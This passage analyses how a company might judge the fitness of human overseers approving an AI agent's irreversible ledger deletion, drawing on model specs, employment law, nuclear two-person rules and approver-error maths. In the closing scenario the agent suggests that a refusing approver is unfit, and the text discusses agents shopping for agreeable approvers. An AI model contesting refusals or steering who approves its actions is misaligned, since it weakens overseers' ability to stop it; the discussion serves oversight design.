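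Under a middle position, an agent that doubts the human may only pause or call another person. If the agent is wrong about the manager, the company loses some time. A 20-minute call costs about $3,300 in frozen payments, and it pays for itself if it raises the catch rate by 0.7 percentage points. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) allows for agents that prompt people to stop them when going ahead would be catastrophic, although this prompting might seem manipulative.

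For irreversible actions, the middle position is best while agents' models of people remain unreliable, but it needs limits. An agent that could pause after every answer it disliked and choose the next approver would eventually find someone who agreed with it. The company should therefore fix the order in which the agent calls people, require it to state its reason openly, and let it question approvals but not refusals.

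### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The current version, introduced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, includes faithfulness to human intent among its five core values. In *our approach to the model spec*, OpenAI explains that it wants models to follow a chain of command, made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, rather than pursue the good of humanity on their own.

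Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that allows a model to point out that a user could later regret sending an angry email, and to help them reflect. But it should not act as though the user has already reached the conclusion the model expects. An agent could therefore warn the manager that a rested person might refuse the deletion, but it could not record a refusal or an approval on the manager's behalf.

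Mowshowitz sums up OpenAI's position as warning people about foolish choices and then letting them choose. This suits a user who risks their own money better than a manager who risks other people's. According to Mowshowitz, the new version also tells models to support shutdown and to report compromised oversight, which could arguably include an exhausted overseer. But it lets users override the instruction to control side effects. A company should therefore put its fitness rules where the overseer on duty cannot waive them.

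Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that accepting oversight "does not mean blind obedience, including towards Anthropic." Claude should not actively undermine people with proper authority who act as a check on it, for example by telling it to stop, even when it is confident in its own reasoning. It may still decline, as a conscientious objector, to take part in something it considers wrong.

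That distinction fits the ledger case. Deleting the ledger after a refusal would defeat the company's check, while the check remains in place if the agent declines to act on a doubtful approval, explains why and calls somebody else. However, Askell and Carlsmith warn that Claude's behavior may not always match the constitution, so the approval software should also enforce the rule.

### What the law lets employers monitor

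The law may forbid a company from using a camera or wristband to judge its overseers. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's introductory text excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the meaning of "emotion", and mentions systems that detect tiredness in pilots and drivers. The ban therefore covers a camera used to detect panic, but not a fatigue detector.

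The payments company probably could not rely on the safety exception. In 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interprets "safety" as the protection of life and health, not property. The guidelines also limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behavior. Under that interpretation, software may look for signs of panic in the words a manager types but not in their typing rhythm. The guidelines do not bind courts, and European data protection law separately restricts the use of health data.

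In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act applies to private employers with at least 15 employees. An employer may require a current employee to have a medical examination, or ask questions likely to reveal a disability, only if doing so is "job-related and consistent with business necessity." The employer generally needs objective evidence that a medical condition is impairing the person's work or making them dangerous. Under federal guidance, an alcohol test counts as a medical examination, but a test for illegal drugs does not.

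A reaction-time game that measures only performance is less likely to count as a medical examination than a wristband that records heart rate. Asking when someone woke up is legally safer than asking why they slept badly. Employers usually may not ask all staff which prescription medicines they take, although they have more freedom to ask when a job affects public safety. Overseers should therefore go through the pilots' checklist privately. The company must keep any medical information it obtains confidential and separate from ordinary personnel files.

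### After a finding of unfitness

When an overseer is found unfit, the first step should be a holding action if one is available. The company needs to test that action beforehand and make sure the unfit overseer can still start it. It also needs to decide who will end it, because a payment freeze that nobody knows how to lift may do as much damage as a bad rebuild.

The decision then passes to the fallback approver, who needs the same authority as the first overseer and access to the independent records, and who must also be assessed for fitness. A company with only one fallback approver may not be able to reach them. If each person on the list answers within ten minutes 80% of the time, the chance that at least one answers is 96% with two people and 99% with three. These figures assume that absences are unrelated, so the real chance is lower if a phone outage or an office party could make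 several people unavailable at once.

If no fit overseer is available, the agent should usually take no action. For emergencies where waiting does harm, the company should decide in advance which reversible step the agent may take alone, such as suspending accounts that an intruder is emptying.

### Nuclear weapons

The US military has dealt with these problems for decades at much higher stakes. Under its two-person rule, two authorized people must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or its critical components, and each must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong. In a missile launch center, two officers must turn their keys together, and a second crew elsewhere normally has to do the same.

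These people also have to qualify under the Personnel Reliability Program. Officials review their medical and personal history before they start. After that, supervisors and colleagues must report any concerns, and people must report their own problems. A commander can suspend someone from nuclear duties for something as temporary as a course of strong painkillers, without treating the matter as misconduct. The company could similarly have several people judge fitness continuously.

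The person who orders a launch faces no such test. The US president can order the use of nuclear weapons without the agreement of Congress, the secretary of defense or anyone else. Officers confirm that the order comes from the president and must refuse it if it is illegal, but they do not assess the president's state of mind. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him.

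Supporters of the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons emphasize speed. A missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and the president might have ten minutes or less to respond. They add that an enemy who expected a second approver to hesitate might be more willing to attack. They also object that a veto would let an unelected official overrule an elected president on the most serious decision in government.

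Critics reply that the rule relies on a single person who may be drunk, ill or panicking. The Constitution allows the vice president and a majority of the cabinet to remove a president's powers, but they could hardly do so within minutes. In 2018 the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that the secretary of defense and the attorney general should certify that any order for the first use of nuclear weapons is genuine and lawful.

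An incident during the Cuban missile crisis suggests that a second person can help restrain an exhausted decision-maker. In October 1962, US ships dropped practice depth charges around the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one crew member, the exhausted captain ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, helped calm him down. Others have disputed parts of this account.

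The argument from speed is strong when missiles are on their way, but much weaker for a first strike, when the president usually has time to consult. The argument from deterrence is harder to dismiss, because some allies rely on the threat of American first use. The payments company has no comparable reason to rely on one approver. It can wait for a second person while payments are frozen, and no enemy benefits from the delay.

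### Why two signatures may count as one

Two approvers improve the catch rate most when they make different mistakes. Suppose each of them misses a share *m* of bad rebuilds, and ρ measures how closely their misses coincide, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Then:

share that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If each catches 60% of bad rebuilds, *m* is 40%. The last column uses the case's figures, where each percentage point of catch rate is worth $5,000.

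| ρ | Both miss | Combined catch rate | Value of the second approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 84% | $120,000 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 72% | $60,000 |
| 1 | 40% | 60% | $0 |

Approvers tend to make the same mistakes when they read the same summary, work the same night shift or fear the same director. The two-person rule does not prevent this by itself. In 2014 the Air Force discovered that dozens of missile officers at a base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating. They were supposed to watch one another but had covered for their colleagues instead.

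Requiring a second signature can mean that fewer bad requests are caught. If each approver relaxes because the other is also checking, and their individual catch rates fall from 60% to 35%, together they catch only 58%, even if their mistakes are unrelated. That is less than one approver would catch alone. Two approvers also refuse more good requests. If each wrongly refuses 5% of good rebuilds, nearly 10% fail to get both signatures.

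The company should therefore give the second approver the independent records before the agent's summary, and hide the first approver's answer until the second has written their own. Ideally, the two would report to different managers and check different things. One could compare the backup with the bank's records while the other tests customers' balances.

### What to record and how to contest it

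A finding of unfitness can embarrass someone or damage their career, so the record should contain facts that others can check and leave out guesses about health or character. For the on-call manager, the assessor could write:

> 02:44. I did not accept the on-call manager's approval of the ledger deletion. The manager told me they got up at 07:40, which puts them over the 16-hour limit. The approval software flagged the concern. Payments have been frozen since 02:41, and the decision passes to the fallback approver. This finding covers only this request.

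The assessor should also record any help they offered, any answer that fell short of the standard, and any disagreement. If the agent raised the doubt, the record should include its exact reason so that someone can later check whether the agent tends to doubt people who question its plans.

The manager should see the entry immediately and be able to ask for a second assessor, who hears the manager's account before reading the first verdict. Payments stay frozen in the meantime. If the waking time is wrong, the second assessor can correct it and question the manager about the deletion. If the manager's only objection is that they have worked well at this hour before, the limit still applies, because the company set it to avoid having that argument at night.

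The manager may also contest the finding after someone else has taken over the decision. European data protection law gives people the right to correct inaccurate data about themselves and to request human review of some fully automated decisions with serious effects. The right to review is another reason to have a colleague confirm what a monitor reports. The company should track how often second assessors overturn findings and check whether managers who refuse requests receive more findings than those who approve them.

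### The ledger decision

At 02:40 the software has a record that the manager has been awake for 19 hours. If the manager taps "approve" anyway, the agent replies that it cannot act on this approval, starts the freeze under the permission the company gave it in advance, and calls the assessor. It does not argue for the rebuild or choose who will decide next.

The rested manager due at 06:00 is the fallback approver. The company could wake them at 04:15, when the comparison on the test copy is ready, and have a decision by 04:45. That would save $12,500 in frozen payments, but it would not be worth it if the broken sleep lowered their catch rate by more than 2.5 percentage points. Nothing gets worse during the freeze, so the company lets them sleep.

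At 10:00, when the deletion is due to be confirmed, the company asks for a second approver. With about $200,000 of expected loss remaining, twenty minutes of a second person's attention is worthwhile if that person catches at least 1.7% of the remaining mistakes. The second approver reads the bank's records first, finds a batch of refunds missing from the new ledger, and refuses. The agent reports that the refusal took only 15 seconds and suggests that the second approver is not fit to decide. The company notes the concern for later review and does not go ahead with the deletion.
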